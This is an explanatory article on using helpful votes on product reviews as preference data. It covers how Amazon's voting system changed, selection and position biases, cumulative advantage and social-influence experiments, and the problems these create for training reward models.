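# Helpful votes on product reviews as a measure of human preference

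## What a helpful vote is and how a total builds up

Many shopping and review sites let readers mark a customer's review as helpful. Each such click is a helpful vote, and the site shows the sum, or vote total, next to the review. Shoppers use the total to choose which reviews to read, and the site uses it to decide which reviews to show first. Researchers also treat vote totals as ready-made records of which texts people prefer, and they train and test language models on them.

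The best-known helpful vote is Amazon's. In the late 2000s, every review on the site ended with the question "Was this review helpful to you?" and two buttons, Yes and No. A reviewed product might then carry a line such as "26 of 32 people found the following review helpful", the example that opens *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities* (2009), by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues. They call the fraction a/b, when a out of b voters said yes, the helpfulness ratio, which is about 81% in this example. They also point out that the vote is an opinion about an opinion, because it records what a second person thinks of the view that the reviewer expressed in a star rating. Much of the difficulty with these votes arises because somebody who loved a book may or may not vote yes on a careful but harsh review of it.

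Around 2009, the usability consultant Jared Spool explained in UIE's *The Magic Behind Amazon's 2.7 Billion Dollar Question* why Amazon began asking shoppers whether a review was helpful. Amazon had carried reviews from the beginning and listed them by date, ten to a product page. The eleventh review pushed the earliest one out of sight, and newer reviews often just echoed the better ones they displaced. Paying editors to pick the best reviews would have cost too much, and shoppers might have suspected the editors of favouring profitable products. Amazon instead let each shopper vote once per review and warned that a vote would take up to a day to count, which made cheating harder. It then moved the three most helpful reviews to the top, making some effort to balance praise and criticism.

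The $2.7 billion in the article's title is Spool's estimate of the yearly revenue that the question brought in. Books, music and films made up about 70% of the $19 billion of goods Amazon sold in 2008, and after watching people shop, Spool credited the promoted reviews with a fifth of those media sales. The figure is a guess, because nobody compared shoppers who did and didn't see promoted reviews. It does show that the button was meant to help people buy things.

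Helpful votes have continued to affect how Amazon displays reviews through several redesigns. *Creating Scalable and Interactive Web Applications Using High Performance Latent Variable Models* (2015) describes a panel above Amazon's full list that showed the "most helpful" favourable review beside the "most helpful" critical one. Amazon also began using votes in the star rating. Its *Update on customer reviews* announced a machine-learned algorithm that "gives more weight to newer, more helpful reviews". The evidence that votes affect the order of reviews is weaker. A customer-service reply that a user copied into the forum thread *ML unfairness here and now* lists helpful votes among the factors behind the star rating and adds that "similar" factors help to rank the reviews.

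A vote therefore records a reaction and also changes who will see the review next. This can lead to position bias, the extra votes a review gets because of where the site displays it, and to cumulative advantage, in which early success brings further success regardless of quality. For example, a few early votes move a review to a better position, where more people read it and vote for it.

### How Amazon lost the "no"

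Amazon removed negative votes in stages. In December 2017 reviewers found that the page listing their own reviews, with up and down votes, now sent them to a profile page without the down votes. Many of them used TART, a browser script that tabulated these counts. Its developer, AnotherFloyd (2017), wrote on the script's discussion page, in *TART not working after Amazon removes rank from Public Reviews*, "There is no current available source for negative votes." In January 2018 another user found that down votes still appeared beside customers' photographs, but Amazon had removed them from there too by the end of the month.

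The "Not Helpful" button itself lasted longer. On 8 November 2018, SellerEngine's *Amazon account holder digest XI 2018* (2018), from a blog for Amazon merchants, reported that Amazon had "started removing" the button from its European sites. It said the change would stop sellers from voting down their competitors' good reviews and their own bad ones. The report is second-hand and does not cover the American site. When Amazon removed readers' comments on reviews two years later, ChannelX's *Amazon Review the Review comment feature to go* (2020) said that readers could still click the helpful button and mentioned no other. Late 2018 is therefore a reasonable date for the removal in Europe, but only a guess for the United States.

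The change matters a good deal to anyone who works with the data. A widely used collection of Amazon reviews from 2014 stores each review's votes as a pair of numbers. *Predicting Helpfulness of Online Reviews* (2020) includes a sample record with [2, 3], meaning two helpful votes out of three. Without the second number, a review with 20 yes votes out of 20 looks the same as one with 20 out of 100, and a review that nobody opened looks the same as one that thirty people voted down.

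Researchers who have both counts can use their ratio. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pre-trained Language Models in Predicting the Helpfulness* (2023) describes this as an advantage of the older data, because the analyst doesn't have to choose how many votes make a review helpful. The study still applies a different kind of cut-off, keeping only reviews with more than ten votes. Researchers who have only a total must choose a number. *An Novel Approach Based on Information Relevance Perspective* tried several cut-offs on Amazon reviews and settled on 12 helpful votes, where its classifier was right 74.34% of the time. This is an odd way to define "helpful", because it selects the definition that the classifier can predict most easily, which readers have no particular reason to share.

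Spool thought that "no" votes also let the system correct itself, because a promoted review attracts more voters, and if many of them vote no, its ratio falls and a better review takes its place. Without a "no" button, dissatisfied readers can only stay silent while the total keeps rising.

The ratio of helpful votes to all votes was not always informative, though. *Review Helpfulness Scores vs. Review Unhelpfulness Scores* (Yu, Gutt and Khern-am-nuai, 2024) reports that reviews on a large Asian restaurant site that offered both buttons in 2016 averaged 5.98 helpful votes and 0.02 unhelpful ones. When more than 99% of votes are helpful, the ratio hardly distinguishes one review from another.

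### From one click to a total

Before a total goes up by one, somebody has to buy the product and write a review. The site displays the review somewhere in a list, and a shopper has to get that far and read it. The shopper then decides whether to vote at all, and only then chooses between yes and no.

Most buyers neither write a review nor vote on one. UIE looked at the last Harry Potter novel, which had sold more than four million copies and had 3,490 reviews on Amazon, or roughly one for every 1,300 buyers. The most helpful of these reviews, posted on the day of publication, had 566 votes, or about one for every 7,300 buyers. The share of readers who vote is more relevant, since plenty of people read reviews and buy nothing, but Amazon does not publish the number of readers.

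That number is a review's exposure, the count of people who actually saw it. Everyone who reads or could use the reviews, including those who never vote, makes up the wider readership. With these terms the chain reduces to a product of three factors:

expected helpful votes = exposure × chance that a reader votes × chance that a vote is yes

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions of the same situation. The formula involves very little theory. If the two chances are the share of readers who voted and the share of those votes that were yes, it holds exactly, as a matter of counting. It is useful because it separates three quantities that a total combines.

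In *The carrot and the stick in online reviews*, Sengo Furtado, Reutterer and Schröder (2021) note that the vast majority of earlier studies treated voting as a single step and tried to explain the number or proportion of helpful votes directly. In their analysis of tablet computer reviews on Amazon, they first examine whether a review gets any votes and then how many it gets. They add that many reviews may have no votes because nobody has read them.

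Two invented reviews show how far apart the measures can come.

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers (exposure) | 10,000 | 500 |
| Share of readers who vote | 2% | 4% |
| Votes | 200 | 20 |
| Share of votes that are yes | 60% | 90% |
| Helpful votes (vote total) | 120 | 18 |

A has more than six times as many helpful votes as B, although B has the higher helpfulness ratio, 90% to 60%. A's lead comes entirely from exposure. A had 20 times the exposure of B but only half the voting rate and two thirds of the yes rate, so the formula gives a lead of 20 × 1/2 × 2/3, or about 6.7 to one. If B had reached 10,000 readers who behaved like its first 500, it would have collected 360 helpful votes, three times as many as A.

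B's higher yes rate is probably not luck, even though B has only 20 votes. A standard 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97% for B's yes rate and from about 53% to 67% for A's, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

The ratio's great merit is that it cancels exposure and the voting rate, but it measures the yes rate only among people who chose to vote. In the example, 98% of A's readers and 96% of B's did not vote. The share of A's readers who found the review helpful could therefore be anywhere from 1.2%, if every non-voter found it useless, to 99.2%, if every non-voter found it helpful. For B the range is 3.6% to 99.6%. The extremes are implausible, but the votes alone cannot rule them out, and narrowing the range requires an assumption about the non-voters. If they differ systematically from the voters, the result is selection bias, the error caused by such a difference between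 observed and unobserved cases.

### Why anyone would want the votes as labels

A preference label is a record that someone preferred one text to another. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers of AI assistants collect many such labels because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a rule for good answers. They use some of the labels to train models and hold back others to test the models.

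A reward model turns these judgments into scores. It is trained to take a text and produce a number, higher for texts that people preferred and lower for the ones they passed over. Developers then have the assistant write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read those answers. Because the assistant learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not the score is deserved, a mistake in the labels can affect many of its answers.

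The step from comparisons to scores usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If text A has score s and text B has score t, then

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^(t − s))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. During training, the computer adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If the analyst labels the two invented reviews by vote totals, the label is "A over B" and training pushes A's score above B's. Labeling them by ratios pushes the scores the other way. The formula doesn't include the number of readers, so it can't correct for A having had more of them.

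Votes still appeal to researchers because paid comparisons are slow and expensive, while shoppers have been voting for years, and their votes are free to use. In 2009, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues gathered more than four million book reviews, over a million of which had at least ten votes each. Many of the voters were also real shoppers with money to spend, unlike annotators working through someone else's questions.

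Each of these shoppers was asked whether one review was helpful "to you", not to compare two reviews. A researcher later compares the two totals and treats the review with the larger one as preferred, although the reviews may have had different readers who wanted different things. The larger total can serve as a preference label only if it records somebody's preference for some purpose. It is unclear whether that preference would be the voters' or the wider readership's, and whether it would be for the review that best helps a person choose a product or for something else that makes people click.

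## Which products and reviews receive votes at all

The reviews on a product page come from people who chose to buy the product and then chose to write about it, so the opinions that readers can vote on are not a random sample. *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) analyzes more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos collected in 2005. Depending on the category, 72% to 78% of the reviews gave four or five stars. A chart of the ratings for a typical product looks like a J, with a small peak at one star, a dip in the middle and a tall peak at five.

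Hu and colleagues attribute this to two biases. Purchasing bias arises because people who expect to dislike a product don't buy it and so never review it, which pushes the average up. Under-reporting bias arises because buyers with lukewarm opinions are less likely to write reviews than buyers who want to brag or moan. In their model, a person's satisfaction is the product's quality plus their personal taste. People buy only if their satisfaction is at least as high as the price, and buyers write a review only if their satisfaction is below one cut-off or above a higher one. If satisfaction across the population follows a bell curve, the distribution of reviews is that curve with its left end and a slice of its middle missing. The average rating then usually differs from the product's true quality, even though every reviewer is honest.

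To find out what ratings look like without these choices, they asked 66 students to listen to a music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and review it, and 60 did. More than 90% of the 60 gave it two, three or four stars, and the average was 3.12. On Amazon, more than 60% of the reviews of the same CD gave one star or five, and the average was 3.54. The students didn't choose the CD or decide for themselves to review it, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap comes from each bias. People may also feel less strongly about a CD they were given than about one they bought.

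Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, came closer to isolating the decision to write a review. They studied 238,809 reviews from four online retailers selling electronics, bedding, jewellery and other goods. Some reviewers had written unprompted, and others only after an email asked them about a recent purchase. Unprompted reviews averaged 3.88 stars and prompted ones 4.3. The prompted reviews included more fours and fives and fewer ones and twos, while the share of threes was about the same. On these sites, customers who wrote only when asked seem to have been mostly satisfied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that mainly lukewarm buyers stay silent. The comparison is imperfect because many customers presumably ignored the email, and almost none of the unprompted reviews carried a "Verified Buyer" mark, so some of their writers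 may have bought the product elsewhere or not at all.

The direction of the bias also varies between platforms. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) describes an Airbnb experiment in which guests received a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews yet. Their reviews were more negative than the ones guests wrote unprompted. Sterner also explains why collecting more reviews doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each rating equals the true value plus an error. Averaging many ratings removes the errors only if they are zero on average. If reviewers are half a star too generous on average, a million more reviews from the same kind of people will give a very precise estimate that is still half a star too high.

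In Askalidis and Malthouse's study, unprompted reviews received 1.2 votes on average and prompted ones 0.8, but about 83% of the votes in both groups were "helpful". Readers therefore voted more often on unprompted reviews without liking them noticeably better. The most likely reason is that unprompted reviews were longer, averaging 300 characters against 160. The retailers also let anyone vote without registering or buying anything, so the voters were a less restricted group than the prompted reviewers.

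### Early buyers

The people who buy a product in its first weeks often have different tastes from those who buy it later. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, give the example of a new novel, whose first readers are often fans of the author. They followed the ratings of 2,203 hardback books on Amazon, from publication until the paperback came out or their data ended in July 2004. The average rating fell over time for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and showed no clear trend for the rest. In their fitted curve for the whole sample, the average starts about 0.42 stars above its long-run level of 3.89 and falls halfway to that level in about four and a half weeks.

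Publishers and authors' friends could have written the first glowing reviews, so Li and Hitt dropped the first five reviews and refitted the curve, which hardly changed. Ratings were also more likely to fall when the author had already published many hardbacks, as one would expect if fans were responsible for the high early ratings. The percentages are probably a little too high, because Li and Hitt tested for trends in a running average. A running average changes slowly by construction, so such tests tend to find trends too easily.

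Early reviews also have the longest time to collect votes. At the retailers Askalidis and Malthouse studied, a prompted review received 0.03 fewer votes for each place later it arrived, and an unprompted one about 0.04 fewer. Over many places that becomes a substantial difference, since the average review has only about one vote. A researcher who keeps the reviews with the most votes will therefore tend to keep early ones, which for a popular author's new book are probably written by fans.

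### Which reviews get a first vote

A posted review may never get a vote. Kuan, Hui and colleagues (2015), in *What Makes a Review Voted?*, studied 37,007 Amazon reviews of 629 DVDs from March 2009 and 89,362 reviews of 1,003 books from April 2010. They left out reviews less than three months old so that people had some time to read each one. At least one person had voted, yes or no, on 76% of the DVD reviews and 82% of the book reviews.

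Kuan and colleagues argue that a review has to catch a reader's eye before the reader can judge it, and that the features that attract attention may not be the ones that help. The clearest case is a rating far from the product's average, such as a one-star review among dozens of five-star ones. They found that such reviews were more likely to get a vote, but that people who voted on them were less likely to vote them helpful.

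The table shows the size of this and several other effects. The first two columns of figures show Kuan and colleagues' estimates, converted into the chance of getting any vote for a review that starts with the average chance (76% for DVDs, 82% for books). The conversion treats their logarithms as natural. The last two columns show the change in the helpfulness ratio, in percentage points.

| Change | Chance of any vote, DVDs | Chance of any vote, books | Helpfulness ratio, DVDs | Helpfulness ratio, books |
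|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one star further from the average | 87% | 92% | −9.9 | −7.5 |
| "Top reviewer" badge | 89% | 93% | +7.2 | +12.9 |
| Review twice as old | 80% | 87% | no clear effect | +3.6 |
| Product's sales rank ten times worse | 69% | 77% | +2.8 | −2.8 |
| Twice as many reviews of the product | 75% | 79% | −1.7 | −2.2 |

Amazon gave the "top reviewer" badge to people who had written many well-received reviews. Their reviews got more attention and more approval, although these figures can't separate the effect of the badge from the quality of the writing. Older reviews are more likely to have votes because more people have had a chance to vote on them. A product that sells well draws more readers to its page, but it also tends to have more reviews competing for those readers. Reviews of DVDs and books with a poor sales rank are less likely to receive a vote, but the ratio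 of helpful votes is slightly higher for one category and slightly lower for the other. Popularity therefore affects which reviews get votes, but it is not a good guide to their quality.

Critical reviews also attract votes. DVD reviews with many negative words and few positive ones averaged 10.0 votes, compared with 4.5 for those with many positive words and few negative ones. For book reviews, the averages were 10.6 and 7.0. Longer DVD reviews were more likely to get a vote, up to about 430 words. For book reviews, which were up against longer reviews, the likelihood rose with length only beyond about 230 words.

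### Why studying only the voted reviews misleads

Most studies of helpfulness drop the reviews without votes, since those have no ratio to explain. Kuan and colleagues kept them, using a method that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s for outcomes that researchers can observe in only some cases. It has two equations. The first gives each review a hidden score for attracting votes:

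vote score = effect of measured features + unmeasured part

The measured features are things like length, star rating and age. The unmeasured part covers everything else, such as a funny first line. A review gets at least one vote if its score is above zero. The second equation has the same form but explains the helpfulness ratio, which exists only for reviews that passed the first step:

helpfulness ratio = effect of measured features + another unmeasured part

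The two unmeasured parts are usually related, so a researcher usually can't safely ignore the reviews without votes. Suppose a review's length, rating and other measured traits gave it only an even chance of a vote, and it got one anyway. It probably had something extra, like that funny first line, which may also have made readers more inclined to vote yes. A review with a 95% chance didn't need anything extra. So the first review is better than typical for its kind, while the second is close to typical.

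Heckman's correction puts a number on the flattery. Among reviews that have votes,

average helpfulness ratio = effect of measured features + c × λ

Here λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is the average unmeasured part of the vote score among similar reviews that got a vote. If the unmeasured parts follow a bell curve, λ is 0.80 for reviews with an even chance of a vote and 0.11 for reviews with a 95% chance. c measures how strongly the two unmeasured parts are related, and Kuan and colleagues estimated it at 0.246 for DVDs. Multiplying λ by c gives about 0.20 and 0.03, so the voted reviews in the first group look about 20 percentage points more helpful than that kind of review really is, and those in the second look about 3 points more helpful.

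To apply the correction, the researcher estimates the first equation on all the reviews, calculates λ for each review that has votes, and adds λ as a variable in the second equation. An ordinary regression on the voted reviews omits λ and wrongly attributes its effect to the features that are included. A feature that attracts votes lowers λ, so the ordinary regression underestimates how helpful that feature is. For DVDs, it estimates the benefit of the "top reviewer" badge at 2.8 points instead of 7.2, and the penalty for an outlying rating at 13.3 points per star instead of 9.9. A larger sample of voted reviews would have the same bias.

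The direction of the main contrast is more certain than the size of the correction. Ideally, the first equation would include something that affects whether people vote but not what they think of the review, such as a randomly assigned position on the page. Kuan and colleagues used the same features in both equations, so the correction depends heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured parts follow a bell curve. For books, it also depends on how they measured readability. With a standard readability score, c was 0.160. When they replaced the score with its two ingredients, sentence length and word length, c fell to −0.029 and the correction almost disappeared. But in every version that included the rating gap, reviews with outlying ratings got votes more often, and those votes were less favorable.

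Even a perfect correction of this kind would account only for which reviews receive votes. It estimates the ratio that an unvoted review would have received from the kind of people who vote, and those people may differ from readers in general.

### The share of reviews with no votes

Kuan and colleagues' figures imply that 24% of DVD reviews and 18% of book reviews had no votes around 2010. Those were reviews of fairly popular titles, with an average of 59 reviews per DVD and 89 per book. *Predicting Helpfulness of Online Reviews* reports that, in Amazon data running to 2014, about half of reviews across books, electronics, films and television, and CDs had no votes. Another 39% had between one and five votes, so a study that requires at least six discards 89% of the reviews. The researchers read some of the reviews without votes and found a number of them insightful, though they didn't count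 how many.

The newest large collection, Amazon Reviews 2023, contains 571.54 million reviews from May 1996 to September 2023, gathered by the McAuley Lab at the University of California, San Diego. Kung, Orlando and Kirimlioglu (2024) analysed about 701,500 of its beauty product reviews in *Were You Helpful*. They do not report what share of reviews received no votes, but reviews at every star level averaged less than one helpful vote, from 0.73 for three-star reviews to 0.96 for one-star reviews.

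Their results contain a clue to the missing share. Kung and colleagues trained several models to predict whether a review had at least one helpful vote, and two quite different ones, a recurrent network and a transformer, both scored exactly 73.19%. The most natural explanation is that both gave every review the same answer, in which case about 73% of the reviews had no helpful votes. (The reverse, with 73% of reviews having at least one, is hard to reconcile with an average below one and a few reviews having hundreds.)

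The data suggest that having no votes is normal in a broad sample of Amazon reviews. They don't establish that the share of unvoted reviews has risen over time, although it is a fifth in the older data and almost three quarters in the 2023 collection. The older figure comes from popular films and books, while the later one comes from beauty products of every kind. The older data also count a review with a single "no" as having a vote, whereas the 2023 collection includes only helpful votes.

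The best model in the same study reached 96.9%, but this figure may overstate how predictable getting a vote is. The model used the number of photographs, the date, and the average number of helpful votes on the reviewer's reviews. Kung and colleagues calculated that average over all of a person's reviews in the data, apparently including the one whose votes the model had to predict. For someone with a single review, the average would then be that review's own vote count.

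### Why totals don't compare across products

Product popularity affects a review's vote total through exposure, which is the number of visitors to the product's page multiplied by the share who see the review. If a bestseller's page gets 100 times as many visitors as an obscure product's page, a review of the bestseller with half the yes rate would still collect 50 times as many helpful votes, other things being equal.

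Few researchers can measure exposure directly, but Yu and colleagues used reading logs from their restaurant site to control for it. The logs recorded between zero and 771 views per review, with an average of 6.34. The average review had almost as many helpful votes as recorded views, so the logs presumably captured only some of the views.

Without logs of how many people saw the reviews, researchers usually compare reviews of the same product. This controls for the product's popularity and anything else the reviews share, such as price, category and the kind of shopper the product attracts. However, the number of visitors cancels out only if the researcher divides one review's vote total by the other's. If one review attracts votes at twice the rate of another, it might lead by 80 votes on a bestseller but by only one vote on an obscure product. A rule that requires a lead of ten votes would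 accept the first pair and reject the second, although both show the same preference.

Popular products also supply most of the pairs. A product with 100 reviews yields 4,950 pairs, while one with ten reviews yields 45, and many of those 45 will be ties between two reviews with no votes. A dataset that compares only reviews of the same product can therefore still consist mainly of opinions about bestsellers, unless the researcher limits the number of pairs from each product.

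Even among reviews of the same product, older ones have had more visitors, and their first voters may have been fans who wanted something different from what later shoppers wanted. An outlying rating or a badge also still brings extra votes. Matching reviews by date would remove much of the effect of age, but two reviews from the same day can still have very different numbers of readers if the site puts one at the top of the list and the other on the tenth page.

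## How display order and earlier votes shape later votes

A helpful vote can lead to more votes by moving the review up the page, an effect called position bias. It also raises the total shown beside the review, which may change what the next reader thinks of the text, an effect researchers call social influence. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) describes how the two effects reinforce each other over time. Position bias can change how many people judge a review without changing their judgments, whereas social influence changes the judgments themselves and so distorts the helpfulness ratio as well as the total.

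The effects of display order and earlier votes are hard to separate in ordinary voting records, because the text with the most votes is usually also at the top. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate them on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that sorts answers by votes. In a simple regression of final scores on early votes, the effect of quality looks like influence, because good answers attract votes both early and late. They instead used instrumental variables, which are factors that shift an answer's position or early votes and have no other way of affecting its final score. Compared with the estimates from this method, ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of the top position by a factor of up to 1.9. The assumption that an instrument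 has no other effect on the score has to be defended by argument because the data can't settle it, so experiments are better evidence where they exist.

### Position and the Matthew effect

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, measured position bias with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw a list of 100 science stories and voted for the interesting ones. In the control condition everyone got a new random order and no vote counts, which let Hogg and Lerman split the votes into two factors:

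chance of a vote = visibility of the position × appeal of the story

They estimated that a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle of the list. The stories' appeal also varied about fivefold. The least interesting story would therefore have got about as many votes at the top as the most interesting story got in the middle.

Review sites don't display reviews in random order, and the first reviews to arrive initially have no others to compete with. *The Matthew Effect in social commerce* (Wan, 2015) found, using Amazon data, that arrival order heavily influenced which reviews voters made "most helpful". The sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect, or cumulative advantage, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In Wan's account, early reviews collect votes because they are visible, and once those votes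 have made them more visible, a second process called the ratchet effect keeps them ahead.

Early reviews could also get more votes because they have been up for longer or because the keenest reviewers write better. Jin, Animesh and Pinsonneault controlled for the time since posting. In their preliminary results from Amazon, early reviews still received a higher proportion of helpful votes than later ones. Askalidis and Malthouse found the same pattern at their four retailers. Greater exposure can't be the whole reason, because more views alone don't raise the proportion of votes that are helpful. Some of the advantage must come from better early reviews, from early voters who are easier to please, such as fans of the author, or from social influence.

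### Two equally good reviews

Cumulative advantage can give one review far more votes than another of equal quality. In a simple model, reviews A and B are equally good and start with one vote each, and every new voter picks one of them with a probability proportional to its current votes. This process is called a Pólya urn, after a model in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and puts it back with another of the same colour. Dev and colleagues note that several researchers have used such urns to model online voting.

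The first new vote is equally likely to go to A or B. If A gets it, A has two votes to B's one and a 2/3 chance of getting the next. The chance that A gets both of the first two new votes is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B has the same chance of getting both, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they get one each. The possible splits are also equally likely after 100 new votes, so each one from 100–0 to 0–100 has a probability of 1 in 101. One of the reviews gets at least 80 of the 100 votes in 42% of runs. If every vote were equally likely to go to A or B regardless of earlier votes, a split that uneven would occur about once in a billion runs.

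The starting votes matter a great deal, as the long-run results show.

| Votes at the start (A–B) | Chance that A ends with the majority | Range containing A's final share in 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 10–10 | 50% | 29% to 71% |
| 100–100 | 50% | 43% to 57% |
| 2–1 | 75% | 16% to 99% |
| 5–1 | 97% | 48% to 99.5% |

A single extra vote at the start gives A a three-in-four chance of finishing ahead. Within any one run, the vote shares settle down, so someone who sees only that run can't tell that another could have had the opposite result.

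Suppose review A is 10% better than review B, so that each of A's existing votes attracts new ones at 1.1 times the rate of each of B's. In this urn model, A's share of the votes eventually approaches 100%, but slowly. If both reviews start with one vote, A is ahead in only about two runs out of three after 1,000 votes, and in about four out of five after a million.

Real readers can vote for both reviews or neither, and because of a site's layout, reviews rarely get attention in proportion to their votes. A one-vote lead may give a review a much better position, which makes the feedback stronger than in the urn model.

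### Whether a visible total changes readers' judgments

Nakayama and Wan (2012), in *An Exploratory Study*, tested how a displayed helpfulness ratio affects readers' judgments of a review. They used the most helpful favourable review of one best-selling vitamin product and the most helpful critical review of another, both real Amazon reviews from April 2011. The 108 participants, who earned extra credit in university courses, saw each review with a high ratio, a low ratio or no ratio, and then said whether they found it helpful.

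| Ratio displayed | Favourable review: participants voting helpful | Critical review: participants voting helpful |
|---|---|---|
| High (100% and 79%) | 60.0% | 73.7% |
| None | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Low (46% and 45%) | 54.4% | 87.5% |

The differences for the favourable review are small enough to be due to chance. People voted the critical review helpful most often when earlier voters had apparently disliked it, which is a contrast effect, the opposite of herding. Nakayama and Wan suggest that readers compare a review with what they expected from its score, so a good review with a poor score is a pleasant surprise.

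The evidence for this is thin. The reported p-value for the gap between 73.7% and 87.5% is .016, but the groups had only 33 to 38 people each, and a test that allows for chance in both groups gives about .15. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much the critical review helped with the decision to buy. The average was 3.91 with the low ratio and 3.53 with the high one, as contrast would predict, but it was lowest, at 3.36, with no ratio. Because each review was for a different product, we can't tell whether criticism or something about that particular review made the difference.

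Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, found herding in a much larger experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the site resembled Reddit, and the researchers manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. They gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, at random, and left a control group alone. Without randomisation, later up-votes might reflect a comment's quality rather than the influence of earlier votes.

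*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that the first person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first viewer of a control comment. The extra vote raised final scores by 25%. An artificial down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two effects cancelled out. Users did not correct the artificial up-votes in this way, although the site had a down-vote button. This counts against Spool's hope that "no" votes would bring an overrated review back down, at least when the error is a single early vote.

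Taylor also explains how they distinguished changed opinions from changed turnout. An artificial vote might have drawn in more people who tended to up-vote anyway. To check, they followed the same users over time and found that the artificial vote increased voting, with little sign that it attracted a different kind of voter. Within groups of similar users, the proportion of up-votes changed, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

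Readers judge news comments for a different purpose than product reviews. *The impact of social influence on the perceived helpfulness* (2018) studied reviews directly, in a choice-based conjoint experiment with 201 respondents. In this kind of experiment, people repeatedly choose between invented options whose features vary, and the researcher infers from the choices how much each feature matters. One feature was the number of helpful votes from other people. Liu and colleagues count the study among those that demonstrate conformity, which is consistent with the news-site experiment but not with the findings on vitamin reviews. Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement. Somebody choosing between two reviews can use the votes to guess which is better, whereas somebody looking at one review with a percentage beside it is more likely to ask if the percentage is fair.

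The most relevant field test took place on Epinions, a product review site. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) summarises the experiment, which van de Rijt and his colleagues published in 2014. They randomly gave unrated good reviews zero, one or four positive ratings. Reviews given four later received 1.19 times as many positive ratings from other people as reviews given none, but only 0.91 times as many as reviews given one. Social influence on product reviews therefore looks real but modest, and having more earlier votes doesn't seem to strengthen it.

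Similarly, when Hogg and Lerman displayed vote counts beside the science stories, the counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or content did. With counts shown, 66% of clicks through to a full story led to a vote, compared with 50% without them. People opened fewer stories when they could see the counts, so part of that rise could reflect choosier clicking, but Hogg and Lerman conclude that the counts also changed people's preferences.

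### Chance and quality in a music market

Nobody can rerun a site's history to check whether its most popular review would win again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several copies of the same market. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, chose from 48 unknown songs to listen to and download. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, and saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads among the participants who chose independently.

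The first of two experiments arranged the songs randomly, so download counts could influence people only through the numbers displayed. The second listed the songs in a column from most to least downloaded, which added position bias. In both experiments, success was more unequal in the social worlds than among the independent choosers. A song's success also varied more between worlds than it would have if people had chosen independently. Both effects were larger with the sorted list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could have almost any level of success.

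Chance had more influence early on than later. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated the songs' ranking in each half with their quality ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The table shows his figures averaged over the eight worlds. The benchmark is the correlation he found for an equally large sample of independent choices, which is below 1 only because of random variation.

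| | Earlier half | Later half | Benchmark, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts shown, random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Counts shown, list sorted by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Later visitors who saw only the counts ranked the songs almost as well as independent listeners would have. The rankings of those who saw the sorted list were improving but had not reached that level, and in one of the eight worlds the correlation fell.

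Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) offer an explanation in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. They separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it after listening, and found that the counts affected only the decision to try it. Visible popularity in this market directed attention, much as position does. This differs from Hogg and Lerman's conclusion about science stories, perhaps because hearing a song leaves a listener in less doubt about whether they like it.

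*Leading the Herd astray* reports a later experiment that tested whether a false ranking could sustain itself. Partway through, the researchers inverted the popularity order, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. Across 12,207 participants, most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole didn't stay inverted. In van de Rijt's reanalysis, the better song gained ground in all 20 pairs where the swap had favoured the worse one. Among the later visitors, the best song, which had been moved to the bottom of the list, was already slightly ahead of the worst in one world (75 downloads to 74) and well ahead in the other (99 to 58).

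### When the better review recovers

According to Van de Rijt, a worse option stays in the lead only if the chance that the next person chooses it is at least as large as its current share. If 95% of earlier people chose the worse option and only 55% of the next ones do, many people are being swayed, but the lead shrinks. The people after them see a smaller lead and are swayed less.

He tested this with 5,068 people and seven choices between two items, such as wallpapers, pieces of music and environmental proposals. When participants saw no counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular item. He then showed other participants false starting counts that gave this item about 93% of the votes. The first 100 people chose the less popular item roughly half the time and the next 100 somewhat less often. In all seven cases, the item preferred without counts eventually took the majority.

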